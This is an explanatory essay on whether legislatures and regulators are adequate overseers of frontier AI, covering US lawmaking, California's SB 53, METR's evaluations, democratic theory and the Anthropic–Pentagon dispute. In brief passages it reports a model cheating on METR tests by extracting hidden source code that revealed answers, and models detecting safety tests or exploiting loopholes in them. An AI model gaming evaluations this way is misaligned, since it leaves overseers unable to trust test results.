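# Are Democratic Institutions Adequate for Overseeing Powerful AI Systems?

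## The institutions and the tests of adequacy

Democratic oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of AI developers by bodies that answer, directly or indirectly, to voters. The main ones are legislatures, which make laws, and regulators, the specialised agencies that legislatures create to apply them. Whether such bodies can oversee the most powerful AI systems became a practical question in 2023, when chatbots were in wide use and lawmakers began to call in experts and company heads. It has since become more urgent, partly because AI agents carried out several hacking incidents in 2026. The question includes both whether legislatures and regulators are able to oversee these systems and whether they should be the ones to do it.

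### What legislatures and regulators can do

Legislatures act mainly by passing statutes. Lawmakers can use them to ban a use of a technology, impose duties on the companies that make it, decide who pays when it causes harm, or set up an agency to oversee it. Lawmakers also control public money, and an agency that cannot afford engineers will struggle to check companies' technical claims. Legislative committees can also investigate by holding hearings and, in many countries, by issuing subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents.

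Shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that works with parliaments abroad, listed what members of parliament could do about advanced AI. Its suggestions included licensing developers, legally requiring independent audits, and making developers spend a significant share of their research budgets on safety and ethics. Members could also summon industry leaders, request records on security, and cross-examine AI experts to check what the companies had told them. The foundation conceded that some of these powers are of little use in countries without an advanced AI sector.

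A statute may say only that a product must be safe and leave a regulator to write the detailed rules that define "safe". Some regulators can also license companies before they operate, inspect their premises and records, fine them, or order them to stop, as an aviation authority does when it grounds a type of aircraft. A regulator has only the powers the legislature has granted it. California's Office of Emergency Services, for instance, receives and reviews reports of serious AI incidents under a 2025 state law, but developers do not need its approval to release a model.

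### How a bill becomes US federal law

Several leading AI companies are American, so the procedure of the US Congress matters more here than that of any other legislature. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual stages of lawmaking and warns that many bills do not follow them in order.

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, which then goes to the committee responsible for its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair decides which ones get attention. The committee may hold a hearing, but the important step is the markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then decide by majority vote whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Many bills that are sent there never come up for a vote.

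In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control what reaches the floor. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting, or they can have the House adopt special terms for the bill and pass it by simple majority.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. No Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on an ordinary bill, so opponents can hold it up indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. To end a filibuster, at least 16 senators must sign a motion for "cloture", which the Senate votes on two days of session later. If three-fifths of senators agree, usually 60 of the 100, consideration is limited to 30 more hours. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. In practice, 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support, and 60 votes are often needed even to begin considering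 it.

Both chambers must then agree on the same text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, but it rarely succeeds, so legislators usually have to accommodate the president's position well before the end of the process. All of this must happen within the two-year Congress in which the bill was introduced.

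Three terms recur in arguments about AI law in the United States. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can do this expressly or by implication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019). ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, distinguishes a federal "floor", which lets states adopt stricter rules, from a "ceiling", which state law may not exceed. It gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor. A must-pass bill is one that Congress cannot easily let fail, such as the annual defence bill, so members try to attach other measures to it.

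Federal preemption matters for AI because states have passed laws where Congress has not. California adopted its law on advanced AI in September 2025, after Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). A federal law that barred stricter state rules could undo such laws without replacing them with anything comparable.

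### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That description is too vague for a court, so legislators look for a measurable threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of California's Senate Bill 53 in the policy archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. A "large" frontier developer, which has heavier duties, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

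Computing power is a stand-in for capability, and it can go out of date. The California legislature therefore told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting no later than January 2027, and recommend changes.

Few companies build these models. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 models launched by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, twelve of them in the last six weeks of that period. The count includes small, cheap models as well as flagships, so it overstates how often the most advanced models improve.

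Many decisions about training and release still rest with the developers. President Trump's administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic sells its Fable 5.2 model to all its paying subscribers but makes organisations apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported in November 2026. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. These precautions may well be sensible, but they leave companies to decide who gets access to a potentially dangerous tool.

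California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous.

Anthropic's experience with one of its own thresholds shows the difficulty, because the company both set the threshold and was the first to judge whether it had been crossed. The threshold is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached that point. It then allowed a review by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"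 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

### Why outsiders care: two measures of capability

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve writing and fixing software. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 180-fold rise in under three years. The 12-hour estimate is very rough, with a METR confidence interval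 of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few tasks that could show the limit of its ability.

A second measure is how fast AI capabilities are improving. In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the models behind the recent gains were unreleased. If METR is right, the most capable systems at any moment may be ones that no legislator and hardly anyone else outside the company has seen.

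Test scores call for caution because they reflect tidy tasks with clear answers, and ordinary work is messier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute where she works, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that performance on real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. But he complains that Anthropic has not released data of the same quality. The companies own the evidence that could settle the argument, which is a problem for anyone trying to oversee them.

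### Five tests for an overseer

The first test is legitimacy, or whether a body has the right to decide. Members of the House face the voters every two years and senators every six. Regulators get their authority indirectly, from a statute that elected members passed. Company directors have no public mandate, which is why the Westminster Foundation for Democracy warned that leaving safety measures to the industry "risks ceding democratic sovereignty". A body with the right to decide may still decide badly, and the other four tests cover performance.

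An oversight body must understand what it governs, which takes both expertise and access. Members of Congress often sit on the same committees for many years and can learn a field thoroughly, but they can't learn what a company keeps to itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement that ETV Bharat printed that policymakers find it hard to gauge the pace of AI progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. Much of what the public does know comes from METR, which had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR's evaluations also have limits. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the result depended heavily on how the testers counted the cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer (METR, 2026).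 By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

The third test is speed, meaning whether the overseer can respond to a new danger before the harm is done. California's Senate Bill 53 took just under nine months from its introduction in January 2025 to the governor's signature, and a state legislature does not face the US Senate's 60-vote hurdle. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that the company released three new families of models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6) between April and early September 2026. A law need not change with every model if its terms still apply to the next release. But when a new danger does require a response, a regulator with standing powers can usually act faster than a legislature that has to write a new law.

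Another worry is whether the body is independent of those it oversees. Failure here is usually called regulatory capture, in which rules or their enforcement come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Campaign money, the hope of a later job, and reliance on the industry for information can all cause it. Private evaluators have a version of the same problem. METR takes no money from the major AI companies but does accept free computing credits from them. It worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could strike out any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR kept the right to tell readers that this had happened.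 McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair point, but outsiders have to take much of the report on trust as a result.

The last test is enforcement, or whether the body can make developers comply. Anthropic denied a small number of METR's requests for data, and METR, which was there by invitation, could not compel it to hand the data over. A congressional committee could have used a subpoena. Enforcement also depends on penalties. Under Senate Bill 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from companies that break the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025). But a fine that is small relative to a developer's revenue may do little to change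 its behaviour.

No institution passes all five tests outright, so adequacy has to be a matter of degree and of comparison with other possible overseers. If Congress is too slow or knows too little, that counts against it only to the extent that another overseer would do better, and the alternatives (the developers themselves, private auditors, and the executive branch acting without new legislation) have failings of their own. METR saw far more of Anthropic's research than a congressional committee is likely to, but it lacked Congress's electoral mandate and subpoena power and could not compel anything.

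The tests also conflict with one another. The 60-vote threshold slows the Senate, but laws that clear it usually have broad support. An examiner who works inside a company learns more than one outside it, but may find it harder to remain independent. How much weight each test deserves depends on the harm. If a mistake can be corrected later, a slow legislature with a strong mandate may be adequate. Speed and knowledge matter much more when it cannot, for instance once a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to copy.

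## The argument that elected bodies should decide, and its critics

The case for putting elected bodies in charge of frontier AI is about legitimacy, the right to decide. It comes from political philosophy, which can help to settle who ought to decide but cannot show whether a particular legislature is quick or well informed enough to decide well. In steps, it runs:

1. People who hold great power over others need those others' authorisation and must answer to them.
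2. Frontier developers hold such power or are building it.
3. Only democratic procedures can supply that authorisation.
4. Elected bodies should therefore set the terms on which frontier developers work.

Most of the argument that elected bodies should decide appears in the *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (2023), prepared for the Senate's homeland security committee. Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, blamed politicians more than companies for the state of AI governance. If a dog chases a child on a bicycle, she wrote, the fault lies with the owner who didn't leash it. In her view, elected bodies have both a right and a duty to govern AI, and they have neglected that duty.

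### Power over people who never agreed to it

Vallor's version of premise 1 is that free people cannot justly live under powers that determine their basic liberties and opportunities if they have no say in those powers, cannot see them and cannot hold them to account. She points out that many uses of AI don't affect anyone's basic liberties. The principle therefore doesn't require a vote on uses such as spam filtering.

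One objection is that we don't normally demand a public mandate from everyone with influence. A supermarket chain affects what millions of people eat, and the only permission it needs is its customers' continued business. AI companies could say the same about their subscribers. But subscribers can consent only for themselves, and AI also affects people and organizations that never agreed to its use, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer feeds to a chatbot or a hospital whose computers an AI agent breaks into.

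Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, distinguishes three requirements for justified power: good ends, proper procedures and the right people in charge. A company could therefore train a safe model, follow careful procedures and still be the wrong body to decide how much risk the public should bear.

Premise 2, that frontier developers hold this sort of power, is harder to establish. Lazar's best evidence comes from algorithms that mediate between people, such as those that run social networks. He argues, in a passage quoted in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025), that such algorithms largely determine what people can do to and with one another. A frontier developer that sells a model to an employer is less directly involved in how people interact, and its competitors sell similar models, so it can't simply dictate terms.

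The premise looks stronger for decisions about releasing models. A developer that publishes a model capable of serious cyberattacks puts people at risk who have never dealt with the company, and in the United States it largely makes that decision itself. The premise also does not depend on the most dramatic forecasts. Vallor considers many claims about AI causing human extinction "wildly exaggerated" but still concludes that democracies must govern the technology.

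Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and argue that some AI systems are now centres of power in their own right, alongside the people, the state and business. They mean that these systems make consequential decisions with little human involvement, not that they are conscious or deserve legal personhood. If so, holding company directors accountable would not be enough. But their examples include screening job applicants and approving loans, where an employer or a bank chose to install the system and can be held accountable for it. For now, premise 2 is easier to defend as a claim about companies than about their products.

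### Why democratic procedures?

Voting is one of several ways to keep power in check. Vallor's own list includes professional standards, shared moral norms and, to a lesser degree than some economists imagine, market incentives. It is therefore unclear why only democratic procedures should confer authority.

The usual argument for letting elected bodies decide is that people disagree and need a way of deciding that the losing side can accept. They differ about how much risk to take for a medical breakthrough, or how much privacy to give up for security, and no expert can calculate the correct answer. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) relies on this argument to warn against replacing formal democratic decisions with language models, even ones that are good at predicting what voters want. It argues that fair and transparent procedures are necessary in practice for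 reconciling people's competing interests and values. The same reasoning counts against leaving such choices to a company's board, however well it predicts public opinion.

Under this argument, elected politicians need not make every decision themselves. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how German constitutional law handles delegation. Any interference with freedom or property needs a basis in statute, and the appointment of the officials who carry it out must trace back through the government to parliament. Private bodies can also exercise public powers, but only with a special justification, such as superior expertise. A legislature could delegate the testing of frontier models to an agency on similar terms, and the agency's authority would still derive from voters.

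A harder problem is deciding whose votes should count. Congress answers to Americans, but American models also affect people in Kenya and Germany, who cannot vote for its members. Their legislatures can regulate how companies sell and use the models there, but they have far less control over how a company in San Francisco trains the models. By the standard of premise 1, Congress has a better claim than a company board to decide for Americans, but its claim to decide for everyone else is incomplete.

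### Who decides, and whether it works

Political scientists distinguish two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on who decides and how they got that power, which in a democracy means elections and participation. Output legitimacy depends on whether the decisions solve people's problems. Engel traces the distinction to Fritz Scharpf's work on the European Union. The EU's defenders argued that it could earn legitimacy from results, such as a common market, even though its voters had only indirect control. Later writers added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the decision-making process.

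The four-step argument is almost entirely about input. It shows why elected bodies have a better claim to decide than AI companies do, but it doesn't show that the output of their decisions will be good. For example, Michigan's elected governor, Rick Snyder, introduced an algorithm called MiDAS in 2013 to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. It falsely accused 40,000 residents, according to the Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, while the state had only 12 staff to resolve and correct fraud allegations.

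Engel and his colleagues tested in a laboratory how much people care about having a say for its own sake. Participants earned money through a tedious task and paid 30% of it as a tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default the computer picked the recipient at random, but participants could pay to influence the choice. The more influence they got, the more they were willing to pay, and the more honestly they paid the tax.

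This result supports input legitimacy less strongly than it appears to, because most participants correctly expected to find the others' choice of recipients acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to get the results they wanted. The experiment involved students giving small sums to charity, not voters facing a dangerous technology, so it proves little directly about AI policy. Still, it suggests that an electoral mandate won't keep a legislature legitimate for long if it keeps failing to solve the problem.

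### When the technology shapes the voters

The 2021 Knight Institute essay sorts the obstacles to democratic regulation of AI into two kinds. The institutional ones mostly threaten output. AI changes quickly, private companies do most of the research, and trade secrecy hides much of it. The harm can also be hard to see. One wrongly denied benefit claim looks like bad luck, and only someone who examines thousands of them can tell that the system is at fault. According to the essay, many agencies and courts will share the work of regulating AI because so many sectors use it, and each will need expertise it may not be able to afford. Lobbying and fear of falling behind China also create pressure against strict rules.

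The other obstacles, which the essay calls "ontological", threaten input. Democracy is supposed to register what people want, but if AI systems shape those wants, it may register what the systems' owners want instead. The essay takes this worry mainly from Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of the technology industry who argues that companies use intimate data to steer behaviour. In one version of the worry, AI deceives people into holding preferences that are not really their own. In the other, power is unequal because a few companies determine which political options everyone else gets to consider.

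The essay finds the institutional obstacles more serious than the worry that AI will corrupt voters' preferences. People can be influenced without being controlled, and someone who sees a conspiracy theory on Facebook can still look elsewhere. Governments, markets and neighbours have also always shaped what voters want.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI has abolished independent judgment, but it is less reassuring about elections. An influence that moves 2% of voters leaves nearly everyone's judgment intact but can still decide a close race. The essay also predates ChatGPT and deals mostly with news feeds and targeted advertising. A voter can now ask a chatbot which party has the better AI policy, and the chatbot is made by one of the companies that the policy would regulate.

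Engel and his colleagues offer some evidence that the choice of chatbot could matter. They gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. When this meant pulling a lever to divert a trolley, all four models favoured intervening more often than human participants did. When it meant pushing a man off a bridge or giving up a patient who would otherwise survive, only Claude was very reluctant. Models that differ this much on moral dilemmas may also differ in how they present political choices, though the experiment did not test that.

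Vallor worries less about manipulation than about people losing confidence in themselves. If they hear often enough that machines will soon be wiser than they are, they may stop believing they are fit to govern themselves and stop insisting on self-government.

### Himmelreich's case against more participation

Some critics accept that democracies should govern AI but object to what others propose in the name of democracy. The best known is Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University. His article "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023) raises five objections to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

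He denies that most AI development needs the kind of justification that participation is meant to provide. A state owes people a say in its laws because it can imprison them, but a company designing a product doesn't usually have that kind of power. He also thinks the demand for participation is redundant, because legislatures, courts and agencies already govern what companies do. Participation takes time and money, so it tends either to favour people who have plenty of both or to burden those who don't. It can also be morally short-sighted, since people consulted about one system may overlook its effects on those who weren't consulted, and a majority can approve of something unjust. It may also be the wrong remedy. If a hiring system discriminates because the labour market does, inviting the public to help design the system doesn't change the labour market.

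The objection about justification bears most directly on premise 2. It is more convincing for ordinary software than for frontier models, because a company whose release decisions could endanger strangers looks more like a public authority than one that makes a photo app. The other four objections are largely compatible with the four-step argument. Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of adding new forums for the public. That fits well with a legislature that writes the rules and an accountable agency that applies them, and less well with proposals for citizens' panels.

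### Should the informed rule?

Jason Brennan, a political philosopher at Georgetown University, rejects more of the argument. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he points out that a single vote almost never changes the result of an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. Many know very little, and those who follow politics closely often accept whatever helps their side. Yet voters' choices bind everyone else. A defendant has a right not to be convicted by a jury that ignores the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made incompetently.

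His alternative is "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable. The forms he considers include an exam for voters, extra votes for the better informed, and a council of experts that could veto laws but not make them. He also considers letting everyone vote, collecting data on what they know and who they are, and estimating what the public would have chosen if it had been well informed.

The book is not about AI, but frontier AI looks like a strong case for its argument, because few voters could say what a training run is and mistakes could do great harm. Frontier AI also reveals a serious weakness in the proposal. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, hope to work there, or depend on those companies for access. An exam in AI policy would give extra power to a group with an unusually large stake in the outcome. Voter exams also have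 a bad history in the United States, where southern states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from the polls.

The philosopher David Estlund raises a more basic objection, that knowing more than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. A doctor may be right about what I should eat without being entitled to control my diet. Brennan replies that nobody has a right to rule incompetently either, which is a fair point against anyone who thinks a mandate excuses everything. But his point is first a reason to make elected bodies more competent, and only then a reason to replace them.

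Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, disputes Brennan's premise about competence. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argues that a group's intelligence depends on how differently its members think as well as on how able each one is. She draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which people look for the best solution to a hard problem, each with their own method, and every method gets stuck somewhere. The most able individuals tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places, whereas in a varied group someone can usually continue from where the last person stopped. Under certain conditions, a random group therefore outperforms a group of the best individual performers.

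She also relies on an older result, the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote can be more reliable than the judgment of any one voter. If voters face a yes-or-no question and each independently has a 55% chance of getting it right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time.

Both results depend heavily on their assumptions. If each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, the jury theorem implies that the majority of 1,001 voters will almost certainly be wrong. The theorem also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, which becomes less likely if millions of them consult the same few chatbots. Hong and Page assume that everyone in the group has some ability to solve the problem and that they all agree on what counts as a better solution, but people often disagree about that in politics.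 The mathematician Abigail Thompson has also argued that Hong and Page's theorem shows much less about diversity than its admirers claim.

Landemore's argument is most convincing where different people know different things. A legislature that includes former nurses, police officers and shopkeepers may notice harms that a group of machine-learning engineers would miss. The argument is much less convincing on whether a given model could help someone make a biological weapon, because adding voters will improve the answer only if some of them know biology.

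### The central bank model

If some questions need experts and others need a mandate, perhaps elected bodies should hand the technical ones to an independent agency, as they do with interest rates. The case for independent central banks rests partly on expertise but mainly on politicians' incentive to break their promises. A government that has promised low inflation has a motive to cut interest rates before an election, so that people vote during the boom and before they feel the rise in prices. Businesses and workers expect this and raise prices and wage demands in advance, so the country gets the inflation without much of a boom. Handing interest rates to officials whom politicians cannot easily sack makes the promise believable. This is why governors of the US Federal Reserve serve terms of up to 14 years.

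AI policy involves similar temptations. Legislators might promise to block dangerous models and then relent when one offers faster growth or a lead over China. An insulated regulator with the power to license models could keep the promise for them.

The comparison with central banks has limits, though. Britain's government gives the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, and anyone can check whether the Bank has met it. AI safety has no equivalent number, and even METR's measures of capability have become less reliable. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that politicians should insulate an agency only if they can give it a clear goal that the public broadly supports, and should not leave it big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. By that test, politicians should keep control of much of AI policy, including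 whether to protect jobs and how far the police may use AI for surveillance.

A narrower role for an independent agency might be consistent with the four-step argument, because elected politicians would still set the terms. A legislature could say what level of danger is unacceptable, and the agency could judge whether a particular model reaches it. Politicians would still need to guard against regulatory capture, which insulating the agency from them does not prevent.

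### Can democracies check this kind of power at all?

Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, thinks all of this misses the point. "If democracy is the answer, you've asked the wrong question," he writes. He gives two reasons, one stronger than the other.

Veitch's stronger argument concerns economic power. Democracies give citizens equal votes while protecting very unequal wealth. Veitch argues that they are designed to work this way, so a legislature that fails to control AI companies has not malfunctioned. He adopts the economic historian Karl Polanyi's claim that the US Constitution put private property beyond the reach of voters. Big technology companies can lawfully avoid much of their tax and move between jurisdictions, and governments that depend on their products are reluctant to expose them.

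Veitch's other reason is that the behaviour of autonomous AI agents falls outside the categories of legal and illegal. He calls this "a-legality". Law works by telling people what they ought to do and punishing those who don't comply, but an AI agent has no fear of prison and cannot stand trial. His main example is software agents that run on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, which no single company or government controls.

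One reply is that the law can act on the people who build and run these systems. Blockchain agents may be hard to trace to an owner, but frontier developers are large companies with offices, bank accounts and data centres. Veitch himself accepts that a court can judge whether a company broke the law by copying material from the internet to train its models. The gap he identifies is real for agents that have escaped their operators' control, which is a reason to regulate the operators before that happens.

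History also counts against the claim about economic power, at least in its strongest form. Vallor reminded senators that Congress began regulating steamboats in 1838, when boiler explosions that even experts often couldn't explain were killing passengers. Its first attempts worked poorly and the rules took decades to settle, but the United States built a lasting system of marine safety without abolishing private property. Veitch could answer that steamboat owners never had the reach of a modern technology company. Even so, his argument gives little support to any rival overseer. He thinks authoritarian states will fail as well, because they cannot frighten an AI agent or count on its loyalty, and he names no institution that would do better.

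### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A 2026 dispute over the military use of AI tested the argument in practice, with each side claiming to defend democracy against the other. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see what the department asked its model, Claude,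 to do.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the limits. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

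Hegseth argued that the commander-in-chief and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The best evidence for this is a statement to the court by Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, officers in the middle of an operation might have had to wait for a decision from a private company whose executives voters could not remove.

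Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A government that can cheaply watch all its citizens can also watch its opponents, and elections mean less when it does. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

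A company that declines to sell something is not governing anyone as long as the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. But he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". If one company pulled far ahead of the rest, its refusal to sell would start to work like a public policy, and Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives would be much stronger.

The government's democratic claim was strong as a defence of choosing its own suppliers, but much weaker as a justification for punishing Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting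 the company of sabotage.

The government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling, and Anthropic was challenging a separate designation, made under a different statute, in Washington, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The appeals court there had refused in April to suspend that designation during the case, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported. After Lin's ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk (the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). The ruling did not require the department to use Claude, and by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems, according to MeriTalk.

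The paradox in the Knight Institute essay applies closely here. Democracies need a strong state to regulate AI, but a state strong enough to do so, and with AI of its own, can threaten the freedoms that regulation was supposed to protect. The essay argues that the law must firmly bind the state before it adopts AI.

Congress was better placed than either side to decide the question in dispute. Where the law does not yet cover the technology, "all lawful uses" leaves the choice to the executive, despite appearing to defer to the legislature, while Anthropic's terms left it to the company. Congress could decide by statute when the military may use AI to monitor Americans or to kill without human approval, and its decision would bind every supplier and every administration until a later Congress changed it.

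Congress had at least written the law that Hegseth used, passing it in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging sensitive military systems. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition. The law also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to explain the basis for his decision to the relevant congressional committees. He sent the committees letters, but he did not say in them what other measures he had considered.

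## Why laws fall behind technology: theory and past cases

Congress had not decided what the Defense Department may do with AI when the department and Anthropic fell out, and legislatures often leave such questions open for years. Political scientists and technology scholars have several explanations for this. Most concern speed, and some also concern knowledge and independence. These explanations describe tendencies, so they can't be used to predict how long a particular bill will take.

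### Too early to know, too late to change

The best-known explanation comes from David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, lawmakers can steer it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built factories, jobs and habits around it, which makes it hard to change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." In 1905, planners could have designed a city around trams instead of cars with little difficulty, but few people could have predicted smog and commuter suburbs. By 1965 the problems were obvious, but millions of people lived where they could not get to work without a car.

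*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the pacing problem as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Passing laws overnight would not solve Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would still not know what to write, but the pacing problem would remain even if they did know. Regulators have the problem too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports that most scholars of administrative law blame the required procedures, analyses and outside reviews, which have piled up until even routine rules take a long time. By the time a rule is issued, the situation it was meant to address may have passed.

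The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls the policymaker's version of this an "evidence dilemma". Rules that come too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that early attempts to regulate computer networks went too far in places. In 1986, for instance, Congress criminalised unauthorised access to computers in such broad terms that prosecutors later used the law against people who had broken a website's terms of service.

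AI may be harder to govern than Collingridge's dilemma suggests, because waiting may not bring the knowledge that Collingridge assumed it would. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become more difficult, since models more often detect tests or exploit loopholes in them. A legislature that waits could face an entrenched technology with no clearer evidence than before. Collingridge did not think the problem hopeless, and he advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to keep looking for signs of mistakes.

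### Veto players, lobbies and rivals

Lawmakers who know what they want still have to agree. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis analyses political systems by asking whose consent a new law needs. He calls each person or body whose consent is required a veto player. A bill can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the existing law, so adding a veto player can narrow the range of bills that can pass but never widen it.

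Suppose the strictness of AI law runs from 0 to 10 and current law is at 2. A majority in the House wants 8, so it would accept anything above 2. The 60th senator, whose vote is needed to end a filibuster, wants 4. She will accept anything between 2 and 6, because 6 is as far from her ideal as current law is. The two chambers can therefore agree on a law between 2 and 6. But if the president wants 1, he will accept only a law between 0 and 2, so there is no new law that all three prefer to the current one.

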